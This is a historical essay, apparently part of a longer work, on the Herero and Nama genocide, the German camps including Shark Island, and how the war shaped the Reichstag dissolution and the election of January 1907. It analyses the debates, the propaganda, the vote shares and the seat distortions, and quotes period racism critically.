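The Nama had fought alongside the Germans against the Herero, but in October 1904 the most prominent Nama leader, Hendrik Witbooi, turned against the Germans. Other leaders, including Jacob Marengo and Cornelius Fredericks, fought their own campaigns and joined or stopped when they chose, so no single battle or surrender could end the war in the south.

In 1905 Trotha offered to pardon the Nama if they surrendered, except for those who had killed whites or ordered others to kill them. He warned that anyone who refused would suffer the same fate as the Herero. Häussler finds that Trotha was more flexible in this war than against the Herero and even tried to negotiate, possibly because the Kaiser had given him no personal orders for it. Witbooi died of a wound that October. Trotha went home in disgrace soon afterwards and the army retired him, but other Nama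 leaders kept fighting.

On 11 December 1904, two days after the telegram that ended the shooting order, Bülow had ordered concentration camps for the Herero who surrendered. He described the camps as temporary accommodation for "the rest of the Herero people". The name and the idea were familiar from the British camps in South Africa. Prisoners had to work for the army, railway contractors and private firms. The army later sent captured Nama to the camps too, and deported some smaller Nama groups to the German colonies of Togo and Cameroon.

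The worst camp was on Shark Island, a cold and windy rock off the harbour town of Lüderitz. The army held 1,795 prisoners there from September 1906. By the following April, 1,032 of them had died, including Cornelius Fredericks, and a new commander, Ludwig von Estorff, moved the survivors to the mainland. The Reichstag election took place in the middle of this period. Across all the camps, the army counted 7,682 deaths among roughly 17,000 prisoners between October 1904 and March 1907.

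Historians disagree about whether the camps continued the genocide. David Olusoga and Casper Erichsen call Shark Island the first death camp, and Zimmerer writes of "extermination by neglect". Kreienbaum sees the camps as a deliberate move away from Trotha's policy. He attributes the deaths to food shortages throughout the colony, doctors who did not know how to treat scurvy, and racist indifference to the prisoners. His explanation fits the early months better than it fits Shark Island at the end of 1906, when the officers could see that most of the prisoners would not survive there but kept them on the island.

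### How many people died, and where recognition stands

Nobody counted the Herero before the war, so historians estimate the deaths by guessing the 1904 population and subtracting the survivors, whom the colonial authorities put at about 15,000 in 1911. A pre-war population of 80,000 would mean a loss of 65,000, and one of 40,000 a loss of 25,000, although some of the missing had escaped to British territory. Published estimates range from just over 10,000 deaths to 100,000, and most accounts give between 40,000 and 80,000. Andreas Eckl has argued that no serious figure is possible.

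The Nama figures have the same problem. DT Next's *Germany's genocide in Namibia* and taz's *Genozidgedenken in Namibia* both put the Nama dead at 10,000, but the first gives this as a third of the Nama and the second as much as half. Those shares imply populations of about 30,000 and 20,000.

German losses are much better documented. About 1,400 soldiers died or went missing, and disease accounted for nearly half of these losses. Germany had some 2,000 soldiers in the colony at the start of the war and about 14,000 at its height. Grawe puts the cost of the war at 600 million marks, or about ten marks for every person in Germany.

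The German and Namibian governments initialled a declaration in May 2021 in which Germany conceded that the atrocities would be called genocide "from today's perspective" and promised €1.1 billion over 30 years, which it refuses to call reparations. The Rio Times' *Namibia Sets Terms for German Apology* (2026) reports that neither side had signed the declaration by the end of November 2026 and that a court challenge from some of its opponents was still pending, although Namibia said it had cut the payment period to 23 years. The German parliament debated the matter again in October 2026 but had still not formally recognised the genocide (Jaura, *Germany’s Colonial Reckoning Returns to the Bundestag*, 2026).

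### What Germans could read about the war

Before 1904 most Germans had paid little attention to the colonies or to Africans, apart from a few short campaigns. Many first read about the Herero in stories that they had murdered and mutilated settlers. Like the British reports from India in 1857, these stories mixed real killings with details nobody had checked. Herero fighters did kill about 120 people, but historians still disagree about whether they mutilated anyone. Much of the press used the stories to justify whatever the army did next. An older picture of Africans as children who needed German schooling began to give way to one of murderous beasts.

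Some missionaries in the colony blamed the rising on traders and settlers. They belonged to the Rhenish Missionary Society, a Protestant body that had worked among the Herero for decades. Nationalist newspapers accused them of siding with the rebels, and in May 1904 Bülow told the Reichstag that missionaries belonged beside their fellow countrymen and could not be neutral. The society had a strong reason to be careful in public, because its work in the colony was at stake. Its missionaries later wrote to headquarters about prisoners dying in the camps at Swakopmund and Lüderitz, but such letters could reach a few officials without reaching many newspaper readers.

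Some soldiers wrote home about shooting prisoners, as British officers had done from India. Several of these letters reached August Bebel, the leader of the Social Democrats, who read from them in the Reichstag on 17 March 1904. One soldier wrote that his comrades caught rebels every day and hanged or shot them, and that the latest order was "to bring no prisoners". Another claimed that the troops shot every Black person they found alive.

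Leutwein was still in command then, and Trotha's proclamation was more than six months away. The letters do not prove an officer gave such an order, but they fit the research of Häussler and Trutz von Trotha, who describe how ordinary soldiers became more brutal on their own, alongside their generals' decisions. The letters also mean that within ten weeks of the rising, a German who followed politics had heard credible reports of soldiers killing prisoners.

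The next important source was a memorandum on the course of the war, which the General Staff gave the Reichstag in January 1905. Deputies were reading an account from the institution that was defending Trotha. Schlieffen took great trouble over a report of this kind. One of his officers remembered that he collected the draft at ten at night, disliked it, and came back with a completely new version at three in the morning.

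The Reichstag discussed Trotha's proclamation to the rebels before the end of 1905. The index of the Reichstagsprotokolle, the record of its debates, places the discussion at the fifth sitting of the session that opened on 28 November. It is less certain when a German newspaper first printed the full text. But reporters covered the Reichstag, so Germans who read about politics could have known about the order roughly a year before they voted in January 1907.

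By 1906, when the General Staff began publishing its history of the war, the army was no longer embarrassed about having driven the Herero into the desert. The history described how German troops had hunted them from waterhole to waterhole like a wounded animal, and how the Omaheke was to complete the destruction that German arms had begun. The General Staff evidently expected readers to be proud of this. But an official military history had a limited readership, and many people who admired the army would never have opened it.

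Far more people read *Peter Moors Fahrt nach Südwest* ("Peter Moor's Journey to South West Africa"), a 1906 novel by Gustav Frenssen, a former country parson and one of Germany's best-known novelists. It follows a young soldier through the Herero war. Medardus Brehl, in Eckl and colleagues, quotes a conversation near the end, after the army has pushed the Herero into the desert. A lieutenant tells Moor that the Herero deserve death "because they did not build any houses and have not dug any wells", not because they killed 200 farmers and rebelled. He adds that God gave the Germans victory because they were nobler and more hard-working.

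The lieutenant's reason goes further than the atrocity stories did, because it applies to every Herero, including children, and would have applied if nobody had rebelled. A reader who wanted revenge for murdered settlers might still think the army should stop once it had punished the murderers. Brehl believes the book did a great deal to shape the view of the war that conservative and liberal middle-class readers shared.

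The sales of *Peter Moor* are weaker evidence of what its readers thought. Publishers printed 63,000 copies in the first year, a very large number for a book about a colonial war. But Frenssen's earlier novel *Jörn Uhl*, which had no connection to Africa, had sold more than 130,000 in its first year. Many people presumably bought *Peter Moor* because they liked the author or wanted an adventure. Still, reviewers praised the book warmly, and the sales show that tens of thousands of households owned a story in which a sympathetic officer defends the destruction of a people.

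Brehl also finds the idea of a higher culture's right to rule among critics of colonial policy. In 1900 the Social Democrat Eduard Bernstein called his party the natural advocate of colonised peoples, yet argued in the same essay that higher cultures had the right, and even the duty, to subject lower ones. Brehl concludes that Bernstein allowed for the disappearance of these peoples as a legitimate result. That seems too harsh, since Bernstein wrote that they by no means had to disappear. But his argument gave socialist readers little reason to oppose conquest itself, as distinct from its cruelties.

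### The Reichstag debates, 1904–1906

When the government first asked for money to put down the rising, in January 1904, nobody voted against it. The Social Democrats abstained, saying they knew too little about the causes. By March, Bebel was arguing that settlers and traders had driven the Herero to revolt, and he denounced the German way of fighting as worse than barbaric.

Other deputies accused him of slandering German soldiers and making excuses for murderers. The historian Helmut Walser Smith, who has studied the Reichstag's colonial debates, cites a speech that Count Ludwig zu Reventlow, an antisemitic deputy, gave within months of the rising. Reventlow called for harsher treatment, warning the house against showing too much humanity to what he called bloodthirsty beasts in human form. He belonged to a small far-right group, so his words cannot be taken to represent the whole house.

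Conservatives and National Liberals more commonly demanded a firmer policy than Leutwein's. Many of them thought he had been too trusting, and they wanted the government to disarm the Herero, break up their political organisation and take their land. These demands fell short of extermination but went considerably further than winning the war, and the government largely met them. In December 1905 an imperial decree allowed the colonial government to confiscate Herero land, and the state later compensated settlers for their war losses. But Leutwein himself had wanted to abolish Herero self-government in February 1904, and settlers had wanted the land for years, so the deputies were demanding policies that the government was already moving towards.

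The Kaiser showed little interest in the war at first. Baroness Hildegard von Spitzemberg, who ran a political salon in Berlin, complained in her diary in May and August 1904 about his "terrible" indifference. A messy campaign against cattle herders offered no glory, and people could not mention it in his presence. He was more enthusiastic by 28 November 1905, when he opened the new session of the Reichstag. He thanked the troops for their "heroic courage" and said he knew he was speaking for the German people, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser on Southwest Africa*. A few sittings later, the deputies discussed Trotha's proclamation.

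The Centre Party had voted for the war, but it also came to oppose the government, mainly over the cost. The army kept spending more than the Reichstag had approved, and the government asked for the difference afterwards. Matthias Erzberger, a young Centre deputy, began to expose waste and corruption in the colonial administration. The biggest scandal concerned Tippelskirch, a Berlin firm with a lucrative contract to supply the colonial troops. The Prussian minister of agriculture, Viktor von Podbielski, had a family interest in the firm and resigned in November 1906.

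Count Hompesch, the leader of the Centre's deputies, put forward a resolution on the supply contracts. For a party that wanted to embarrass the government, the contracts were a safer issue than the killing of prisoners, because Catholic voters could be angry about overpriced boots without having to decide whether German soldiers were murderers. The Centre's focus on contracts also made it an uncertain ally for Bebel. His party and the Centre would refuse the war money together in December 1906, but the Centre was chiefly concerned with the war's cost, while Bebel had spent nearly three years attacking how the army fought.

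## The German election of January 1907

Late in 1906 the German government asked the Reichstag for another 29,220,000 marks because of the war in South West Africa. The deputies are very unlikely to have received the request on 2 August, the date some reference works give. The Deutsches Historisches Museum quotes Bülow from a colonial debate on 28 November, and the bill was only at its second reading on 13 December.

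### The vote of 13 December 1906

The two sides were closer than they sounded during the campaign. Bülow promised to reduce the force in the colony to about 8,000 men by April 1907 and to withdraw more as the fighting allowed. The Centre wanted 4,000 men home by the end of March, which would have left about the same number. But it also wanted the army to prepare to cut the force to 2,500 men after that, and it offered only 20,288,000 marks, about 30 percent less than the government had requested. Bülow would not let the Reichstag fix troop numbers in advance.

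The left liberals proposed granting the whole sum if 4,000 men came home within the financial year. They named no final figure, and the government found this compromise acceptable. According to *Auflösung des Reichstags*, a report in the Saale-Zeitung, a liberal newspaper from Halle, the house rejected it by 176 votes to 171. The house then rejected the government's own bill. The usual count is 177 to 168, though the newspaper reported 178 to 168.

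The Social Democrats, the Centre and the Polish deputies refused the money, for different reasons. The Social Democrats thought that existing colonial policy harmed both the colonised peoples and the Germans who paid for it. The Poles generally opposed the government, which was restricting the use of their language. The Centre objected to the cost and to the size of the force. One of its leaders, Peter Spahn, pointed out that 8,000 German soldiers faced only 300 armed Nama. Both the Centre and the Social Democrats also argued that the Reichstag's control of the budget meant nothing if deputies had to approve whatever the army wanted.

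Bülow then read out the emperor's order dissolving the Reichstag. People in the public galleries clapped. Count Ballestrem, the Reichstag's president and a Centre deputy, led three cheers for the emperor, and the deputies joined in enthusiastically. The constitution required an election within 60 days, and the government chose 25 January, six weeks away.

### Why Bülow did not look for a compromise

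Bülow could have kept negotiating. Weitzel (2022), in *Das Thema Kolonialismus im Freiburger Reichstagswahlkampf 1906/1907*, follows the historian Frank Oliver Sobich, who thinks a deal with the Centre was quite possible at a later reading. The sum in dispute was only about nine million marks, and an Osnabrück newspaper doubted that a smaller grant would do much to restrict an army that had overspent throughout the war.

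The Centre itself was probably Bülow's larger problem. He had governed since 1900 with conservatives, liberals and the Centre, which held 100 of the 397 seats. Without it, the parties he could hope to unite had about 173 seats, 26 short of a majority. The emperor and some senior officials disliked the government's dependence on a Catholic party. Bülow had lost some of the emperor's trust and hoped to regain it by finding a different majority.

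A quarrel over Togo, another German colony, led Conservatives and National Liberals to accuse the Centre of running a second government. Hermann Roeren, a Centre deputy, had negotiated with the colonial department on behalf of a Catholic mission that had fallen out with local officials. In February 1906 he testified under oath that his party would vote no more money for the colonies unless the department settled the case of an official named Wistuba as the Centre expected. Bernhard Dernburg, a banker who had just taken over the colonial department, clashed with Roeren over this in the Reichstag shortly before the vote.

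Constantin Fehrenbach, a Centre politician and future chancellor, told an audience in Freiburg that the war money was only the outward occasion for the dissolution and that the real issue was his party's position in the Reichstag. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Bülow's haste supports his claim. Sobich adds that if the government had to bargain for its colonial money, people at home and abroad might conclude that only a small minority wanted Germany to be a world power, which was another reason for the haste. There was also a real dispute about who should decide how many soldiers stayed in the field, but Bülow could have continued it without an election.

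### The charge of abandoning the troops

Bülow gave his supporters their main accusation in his last speech before the vote. He asked whether German soldiers should turn back, so close to victory, because a timid government had deserted them out of regard for the parties. He spoke of the honour of German arms and reminded the house that the British, French and Dutch had fought colonial wars without flinching. *Bernhard von Bülow löst aufgrund der kolonialen Streitfrage den Reichstag auf*, published by German History in Documents and Images, reproduces the stenographic record of the speech.

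Duke Johann Albrecht of Mecklenburg, the president of the German Colonial Society, went further and claimed that the vote was meant to force brave German warriors to retreat before "wild, thieving Hottentots". The claim was unfair to the Centre, whose plan would have left about 8,000 soldiers in the colony at the end of March, as many as Bülow's plan would have.

The charge also became less plausible as the campaign went on. On 28 December the main liberal newspaper in Freiburg reported that the Bondelswarts, the largest Nama group still fighting, had surrendered and that the army expected the war to end soon. So for the last four weeks of the campaign, the government's supporters were accusing their opponents of abandoning troops who had almost nobody left to fight. Like British voters in 1900, Germans went to the polls believing that the war was nearly over.

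Most of the press took the government's side, as did several large nationalist organisations. The Navy League, which campaigned for a bigger fleet, handed out election literature. Bülow sent a New Year's letter to another of these groups, the Imperial League against Social Democracy. Liberals in Freiburg reprinted parts of it in a leaflet, mostly the passages that attacked the Centre.

Weitzel's study covers only the electoral district around Freiburg, a mostly Catholic city in the south-west. The liberal candidate there, the judge Rudolf Obkircher, asked whether the German Empire should submit to "an un-German power", by which he meant political Catholicism. He also talked about tariffs, inheritance tax and the welfare of farmers. On the colonies, he promised to protect the nation's honour but to watch the cost. Across Baden, the liberals campaigned more on hostility to the Centre than on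 the colonies.

Ernst Fabricius, a professor of ancient history who supported Obkircher, was a more warlike speaker. He told a liberal meeting on 29 December that the troops had suffered terribly against a stronger enemy. He blamed the Centre for delaying a railway and so forcing sick soldiers to travel on ox carts over dreadful tracks. He referred his listeners to the General Staff's history of the war for an account of the army's achievements. That history openly described the pursuit of the Herero into the desert.

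### The professors and their 700,000 pamphlets

A group of Berlin professors set out to reach men who had not voted in 1903. Gustav Schmoller, one of Germany's best-known economists and a friend of Bülow, founded the Colonial-Political Action Committee with a younger colleague, Gottfried Zoepfl. On 27 December they published an invitation to a "counter-action" against people who played down the value of the colonies. The 42 signatories were mostly professors, but they included the composer Richard Strauss and the painter Max Liebermann.

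So many people came to the first meeting, at the Royal Academy for Music on 8 January, that the organisers had to close off the hall. Schmoller told the audience that their target was the three million Germans who had not bothered to vote in the last election. The audience gave 2,347 marks on the way out. Women could not attend, and the feminist Minna Cauer sent a protest. She objected to men excluding women from working for colonialism, not to colonialism itself.

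*The Professors' Africa* (Grimmer-Solem 2007) traces the committee's work through Schmoller's papers and concludes that Schmoller and Zoepfl, not the government, started the committee. Even if they did, it campaigned for the government. Zoepfl had worked in the Foreign Office that year, and Dernburg gave the main speech on 8 January. On 19 January Bülow gave a major campaign speech at the committee's dinner in a Berlin hotel and called on "national" parties from the conservative right to the progressive left to unite. The committee later sought money from the Foreign Office's colonial section.

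The committee printed two pamphlets, a record of the first meeting and a *Colonial-Political Guide* by the historian Gustav Roloff. It gave away nearly 700,000 copies, about one for every 19 eligible voters, at a cost of just over 27,000 marks, or about four pfennigs a copy. Primary school teachers received 114,000 copies, chambers of commerce, trade and agriculture at least 75,000, and newspapers and party offices tens of thousands more. The Navy League helped with distribution and slipped two cruder pamphlets into the parcels for teachers. One title accused Erzberger, the Centre's main critic of colonial spending, and the Social Democrat Arthur Stadthagen of running a "colonial factory of lies". Schmoller's committee publicly denied any connection with that pamphlet.

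These numbers do not measure how many votes the professors won. The professors commissioned the guide only two weeks before the election, and they kept distributing their literature afterwards. Grimmer-Solem says the literature's effect on the election is not his main point. He thinks its moderate tone and scholarly authority made the empire respectable, particularly to teachers and their pupils. A headmaster near Bochum told Schmoller in February that every pupil had to read one of the pamphlets before leaving school, but those boys were too young to have voted in January.

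The committee's literature addressed violence against Africans. Dernburg called the native population the colonies' most important resource and said the task was to make Africans productive. He said some would no doubt perish in the process, as some wild animals had when civilisation arrived, and gave the United States as an example. He wanted to help the Herero recover because they were valuable cattle farmers. He spoke of breaking the Nama of their vagrant and dangerous habits.

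Roloff's guide played down the mistreatment of Africans by stressing the benefits of European civilisation and Germany's supposedly good record compared with its rivals. An appendix described how settlers in colonial Virginia had massacred the native population and seized its land. Grimmer-Solem thinks Roloff included such episodes mainly to excuse the recent brutality in South West Africa. Readers could conclude that massacres were a regrettable but normal part of building a colony.

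Grimmer-Solem's detailed summary of the speeches and the guide includes neither Trotha's proclamation nor the camps. Prisoners were dying on Shark Island while the professors met in Berlin. Anyone who read only this literature would have learned that German rule had involved some brutality, but would have had little idea of its scale. Still, Roloff excused the brutality, which he had no reason to do unless he expected readers to have heard about it.

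### What the Centre and the Social Democrats told voters

The Centre did not campaign against the war. In a Freiburg leaflet, it told voters that it had approved everything necessary for Germany's security and honour. It put the cost of the risings at 400 million marks so far, with another 200 million to come by April 1908, and complained that this left too little for culture and officials' pay. It cited the Bondelswarts' surrender as proof that it had been right about the troops. It also warned that the government wanted a more obedient Reichstag that would approve any spending on the army, navy and colonies.

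Fehrenbach made the constitutional argument to about 2,000 people on 28 December. He said that if the Reichstag could not question a military request, Germany had absolutism. He reminded them of Köpenick, a town near Berlin where, two months earlier, soldiers had obeyed a swindler in a captain's uniform who ordered them to arrest the mayor.

Fehrenbach said much less on behalf of the Africans. He called the Nama groups a pack of thieves, though capable of education. He mentioned that the risings had greatly reduced the native population, which the colony needed for labour. He also praised missionaries for nursing captive Herero back to health, although about half of the prisoners in the army's camps died. Erzberger told a rally on 24 January that caring for the black population should be central to colonial policy. But according to a Catholic newspaper's report, the colonial scandals he listed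 were all financial. Weitzel notes that Erzberger's pamphlet on the colonies did not criticise Trotha's policy of extermination either.

The Social Democrats attacked colonial policy itself, mainly because workers paid for it. In their Freiburg leaflet, they said the colonies enriched a few companies while taxes fell on the poor. Wilhelm Kolb, a member of the Baden parliament, said the colonies were not worth a shot of powder. At the party's final rally, on 22 January, speakers called the colonial question rather secondary and gave more attention to taxes, social legislation and, above all, food prices. The party newspaper that Freiburg's workers read also gave the colonies much less space than its rivals did, and it ran several articles on meat prices.

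Even the Social Democrats did not reject colonial rule altogether. Bebel had told the Reichstag on 1 December that colonial policy was not in itself a crime, and that his party would support colonisers who came as liberators, friends and teachers. A speaker at the Freiburg rally said much the same. A worker who voted for Bebel's party in January 1907 may have been protesting against high meat prices rather than the army's methods.

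The left liberals are harder to classify. They had voted for the war money, but the Saale-Zeitung, which supported them, called for colonial reform and condemned the oppression and exploitation of Africans. It argued that a parliament could not suddenly cut off money for a war already under way. Bülow needed the votes of people who wanted a better colonial policy but were willing to fund this war to its end first.

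### The results

The first round took place on Friday, 25 January. Both election days were working days, which made voting difficult for men who worked far from home, and some employers would not let their workers leave. Turnout still rose from 76.1 percent in 1903 to 84.7 percent, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Elections to the Reichstag (1890–1912)*.

The vote counts below are for the first round and come from *Reichstagswahlen*, a table in the official statistical yearbook for 1908. The seat counts come from the German History in Documents and Images table, which lists 105 seats for the Centre in 1907. Other sources list 101 or 104. The yearbook lists 104 because it counts the parliamentary groups in February 1908, when one seat was vacant.

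| Party | Votes 1903 (millions) | Votes 1907 (millions) | Seats 1903 | Seats 1907 | Votes per seat 1907 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 3.01 | 3.26 | 81 | 43 | 75,800 |
| Centre | 1.88 | 2.18 | 100 | 105 | 20,800 |
| Poles | 0.35 | 0.45 | 16 | 20 | 22,700 |
| National Liberals | 1.32 | 1.63 | 51 | 54 | 30,200 |
| Left liberals (three parties) | 0.87 | 1.23 | 36 | 49 | 25,200 |
| Conservatives | 0.95 | 1.06 | 54 | 60 | 17,700 |
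| Reich Party (moderate conservatives) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 21 | 24 | 19,700 |

The election gave Bülow his majority. The conservative and liberal parties in the table, together with 22 deputies from antisemitic and agrarian groups, held 209 seats, ten more than they needed, and some independents also supported him. But he failed to weaken the Centre, which gained five seats and remained the largest party. His new majority came from the defeat of the Social Democrats, who lost 38 seats although their vote rose by about 248,000.

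### How the Social Democrats gained votes and lost seats

Higher turnout was part of the reason. In 1903, 3.0 million eligible men had not voted, as Schmoller said. Based on Würzburger's estimate of how many men stay home because of illness and other normal causes, a campaign could have reached at most about two million of them. By 1907 the number of non-voters had fallen to about 2.05 million, although the electorate had grown.

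About 1.77 million more people voted in 1907 than in 1903. If turnout had stayed the same, the growth of the electorate would have added about 625,000 votes, so higher turnout accounts for the other 1.14 million. The Social Democrats received only one-seventh of the total increase, and their share fell from 31.7 percent to 29.0 percent. They needed to gain about 560,000 votes to keep their old share. The parties supporting Bülow gained about 930,000. These net figures do not show how the new voters voted, because some men who had voted in 1903 must also have changed parties and others had died.

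The fall in the Social Democrats' share of the vote explains only some of their lost seats. If seats had matched votes exactly, they would have won 126 seats in 1903 and 115 in 1907, a loss of 11. They won 45 fewer than their proportional share in 1903 and 72 fewer in 1907. On this rough calculation, they lost the other 27 seats because their votes converted into seats less efficiently. The calculation probably understates the effect of turnout, because a party that loses a few points everywhere can lose many close districts at once.

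Unequal districts were an old problem for the Social Democrats, whose voters lived mostly in large cities. The district boundaries in 1907 were still those of 1871, although the Deutsches Historisches Museum attributes the party's losses that year partly to new ones. The old boundaries can explain why the party did badly in both 1903 and 1907, but not why it did so much worse the second time. In 1903 the party needed about 37,200 votes for each seat and the Conservatives about 17,600, a ratio of roughly two to one. By 1907 the ratio was more than four to one.

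Most of that change probably came from pacts among the Social Democrats' opponents. The government mediated an agreement between conservatives and liberals to support each other in run-offs. In some districts they also avoided competing against each other in the first round.

A made-up district shows how higher turnout and party pacts worked together against the Social Democrats. Suppose 9,500 men vote in 1903 and the Social Democrat wins outright with 4,900. In 1907, 11,300 men vote. He gains 250 votes, but because turnout has risen, his 5,150 are no longer a majority and he faces a run-off against the National Liberal, who has 3,800. A left liberal with 2,350 is eliminated. If the left liberal's voters split evenly in the run-off, the Social Democrat wins by 6,325 to 4,975. If the two liberal parties have a pact and four in five of those voters follow it, he loses by 5,680 to 5,620.

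In Freiburg's district, the Centre candidate, a baker named Carl Hauser, led the first round with 13,495 votes. Obkircher had 10,519 and the Social Democrat Ernst Kräuter 6,282. The two parties that had refused the war money together won 65 percent of the vote, but they had no pact, and the Social Democratic leaders in Baden told their supporters to abstain from the run-off on 5 February. Hauser won it by 15,591 to 12,486. Weitzel estimates that about a third of Kräuter's voters chose Hauser, a third chose Obkircher and a third stayed at home, assuming that everyone else behaved as they had in the first round. Even so, quite a few men who had just voted for a critic of the colonial war must have then voted for a supporter of it, perhaps because they disliked the Catholic Centre more.

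### How many had voted for the parties that refused the money

In the first round of the 1903 election, the Social Democrats, the Centre and the Poles together won 5.23 million votes, or 55.1 percent. In 1907 their total rose to 5.89 million, but their share fell to 52.3 percent. The 1907 total is very close to the figure for Bülow's opponents in the cable that reached New Zealand that February.

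The three parties that had refused money for the war gained about 660,000 votes and kept a majority of the votes cast, but their seats fell from 197 to 168. The parties supporting Bülow increased their share of the vote from about 39 percent to 41 percent and gained 36 seats. Small parties and independents won the rest of the vote.

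## What German voters endorsed in 1907, and what followed

When the new Reichstag met in February 1907, the Kaiser told the deputies that German troops had beaten the hostile peoples of South West Africa except for "a few last remnants". He expected to bring many of the soldiers home, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser Opens the Reichstag (1907)*. The government had fought the election to fund this war, which was now almost over. It won a majority of the seats, although most voters chose parties that refused the money. Historians still disagree about what the voters were deciding.

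### What the election was about

Grimmer-Solem calls the 1907 election "a national referendum on the entire German colonial endeavour". Crothers's *The German Elections of 1907* (1941) traces how German opinion on national questions changed from 1871 to the vote. Lahmann, who relies heavily on Crothers, thinks the result proved that the government's appeal to patriotism had worked. He points out that the election produced the first solidly pro-colonial majority since the empire was founded.

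The best evidence for reading the 1907 election as a referendum on the colonies is what the government told voters. On the day the Reichstag was dissolved, Bülow said in a speech reproduced in German History in Documents and Images that the question was whether Germany wanted to keep its colony. Dernburg then toured the country arguing that the colonies would be profitable. But a referendum counts every vote equally, and by that count Bülow would have lost. His opponents also weren't proposing to leave Africa. The Centre had offered 20 million marks for the same war, so Catholics who voted for it were not voting against the colonial empire.

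Some historians, most famously Hans-Ulrich Wehler, have explained German expansion as "social imperialism", in which the ruling classes used overseas ventures to distract Germans from conflicts at home and to unite the propertied classes against the socialists. In a 1961 article in an East German journal, Dieter Fricke investigated who had paid for the 1907 election campaign. The theory of social imperialism fits the government's preparations well, since Bülow had been courting the left liberals for months and his officials helped arrange the pacts against the Social Democrats.

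It fits the Berlin professors less well. They founded their Colonial-Political Action Committee themselves, and a letter that Grimmer-Solem found in Schmoller's papers suggests that the government was a disorganised patron. The Foreign Office had approved 4,000 marks for the committee, about 15 percent of what the pamphlets cost, but someone mislaid the paperwork, and a month after the first round the committee was still chasing the money. The delay suggests that the government was not directing the professors.

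Wolfgang Reinhard made a more basic objection in 1978, which Grimmer-Solem summarises. He argued that historians who looked for the causes of German policy inside Germany had overlooked how much the African risings affected German politics. The Herero and Nama kept the army fighting for three years. The cost turned the Centre against the government, and without the war there would have been no war budget to vote down. Reinhard is surely right. The Kaiser and his ministers had not wanted a long and inglorious campaign against cattle herders, so they can hardly have planned it as a distraction. But the cost of the war doesn't explain why Bülow called an election over a gap of nine million marks instead of bargaining.

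The Centre Party's power in the Reichstag better explains why Bülow dissolved it. Bertram (1964), in *Die Wahlen zum Deutschen Reichstag vom Jahre 1912*, writes that Bülow did so over a secondary matter to end the government's dependence on the party. Grimmer-Solem (2019), in *Empire in Crisis*, calls the election a referendum on empire but likewise attributes Bülow's decision to his wish for a stable bloc of liberals and conservatives.

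Much of the campaign was openly anti-Catholic. The day after the dissolution, the conservative Breisgauer Zeitung told its readers in Freiburg that the Centre always put its own religious interests first, while the Social Democrats had at least fought openly (quoted in Weitzel). Catholics over 40 could remember the Kulturkampf, Bismarck's campaign against their church in the 1870s, and Grimmer-Solem finds that Bülow's supporters revived its language about "enemies of the Reich". Becker (1986), in *Kulturkampf als Vorwand* ("Kulturkampf as a pretext"), connects the election with the question of whether Germany would become a parliamentary state. His title suggests that even the attack on Catholics was a cover for a dispute about the Reichstag's power.

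These explanations conflict less than they seem to. Bülow used the war mainly to end his reliance on the Centre Party. He then campaigned on the colony and the army's honour because he expected them to win votes. So even if the war was a pretext for Bülow, it may have been a real reason why many people voted for his allies.

It is harder to establish which voters switched parties. In *The lessons of the German elections*, Neumann (1907), a socialist who thought Germany's socialist party too moderate, claimed that thousands of middle-class radicals had voted for it in 1903 and returned to the liberals in 1907. If so, the party's net gain of about 248,000 votes combines a loss of middle-class voters with a larger gain among others. In *The Kaiser's Voters*, Sperber (1997) applies statistical methods to all thirteen general elections held in the empire before 1914.

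Methods of this kind compare many districts because nobody recorded how individuals voted. If 1,000 more men vote in a district than last time and the National Liberal gains 800 votes, all 800 may come from former non-voters. Alternatively, 800 Social Democrats may have switched to him, while 800 of the new voters replaced them and the other 200 chose the Centre. If liberals gained most wherever turnout rose most, it becomes more likely that their gains came from former non-voters. But even a perfect estimate of these shifts would not show whether a man voted for the war in Africa or against his Catholic neighbours.

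### What a voter could say about the violence

Nobody could vote for Trotha's extermination order in 1907, because the General Staff had withdrawn it two years earlier. Bülow had asked the Kaiser to overrule Trotha, and the Reichstag had little to do with it. Oswald (2022), in *Europe During the Scramble*, writes instead that the Reichstag persuaded the Kaiser to retract the order. If that were true, the voters of 1907 would have punished deputies who had helped to stop a genocide.

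A voter who followed politics could still have known a good deal about German violence in Africa, although the camps were harder to learn about. The Reichstag had heard soldiers' letters about shooting prisoners and had discussed the proclamation. From 1905 the press reported scandals from other colonies. Weitzel describes how Jesko von Puttkamer, the governor of Cameroon, had 24 chiefs sentenced to forced labour after they complained about him. Shortly before the dissolution, the Centre deputy Hermann Roeren told the Reichstag about an official in Togo who had his cook beaten so badly that the man died within a day.

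According to Weitzel, Frank Oliver Sobich concludes that Germans had learned from reporting on the war to see Africans as beasts, and that they broadly accepted the policy of annihilation. Ulrich van der Heyden describes a frenzy of enthusiasm for the war among much of the population. Plenty of what newspapers and nationalist societies printed supports both accounts. The election result is less conclusive, because the parties that supported Bülow won about 41 percent of the vote. Turnout was 84.7 percent, so only about 35 percent of the men entitled to vote chose them.

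Those men did not all want the same thing either. Dernburg had promised the Reichstag in November 1906 that he would prosecute officials who mistreated Africans, and he had already cancelled the Tippelskirch supply contract. His campaign speeches were mostly about railways, cotton and better-trained administrators. Grimmer-Solem thinks the talk of reform was meant to cure a "colonial fatigue" that seemed to have spread through the public. If he is right, the people running the campaign did not believe that Germans wanted more killing. The same majority could draw votes from a left liberal in Halle who wanted victory and decent treatment of Africans, and from an antisemite who agreed with Count Reventlow that the army had been too humane.

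A voter who wanted the prisoners off Shark Island had no obvious candidate in 1907. The Social Democrats came closest, but a vote for them would have been indistinguishable from a protest against the price of meat.

At most, the results show that a large minority of German voters endorsed the war. Many of them must have known something of its methods and were willing to overlook them. There is little evidence that they demanded harsher ones. They were not rewarding Trotha, who had left the colony in disgrace more than a year earlier. Still, every party that had defended the army's conduct gained seats.

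### What the election changed in South West Africa

The new majority granted the war money that the old Reichstag had refused. This affected the fighting very little, because the Bondelswarts had surrendered before Christmas and the Kaiser declared the war over at the end of March. Bülow and the Centre had differed mainly over how far to cut the force after that, so the election probably kept more German soldiers in the colony in 1907 than a compromise would have. Some fighting continued, and in March 1908 several hundred soldiers on camels attacked Simon Kooper's Nama in the Kalahari. But the 2,500 men the Centre had wanted to keep in the colony could also have mounted an expedition of that size.

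The clearest changes were in administration and railway building. In early 1906 the Centre and the Social Democrats had defeated plans for a separate Colonial Office and a longer southern railway. Lahmann reports that the government reintroduced most of the bills it had lost and that the new Reichstag passed them unamended. Dernburg became the first head of the Colonial Office in May 1907, and the railway reached Keetmanshoop in June 1908. Railway contractors had been using prisoners from the camps as labourers, so money for railways did not necessarily help the people whom Dernburg had called the colony's most important resource.

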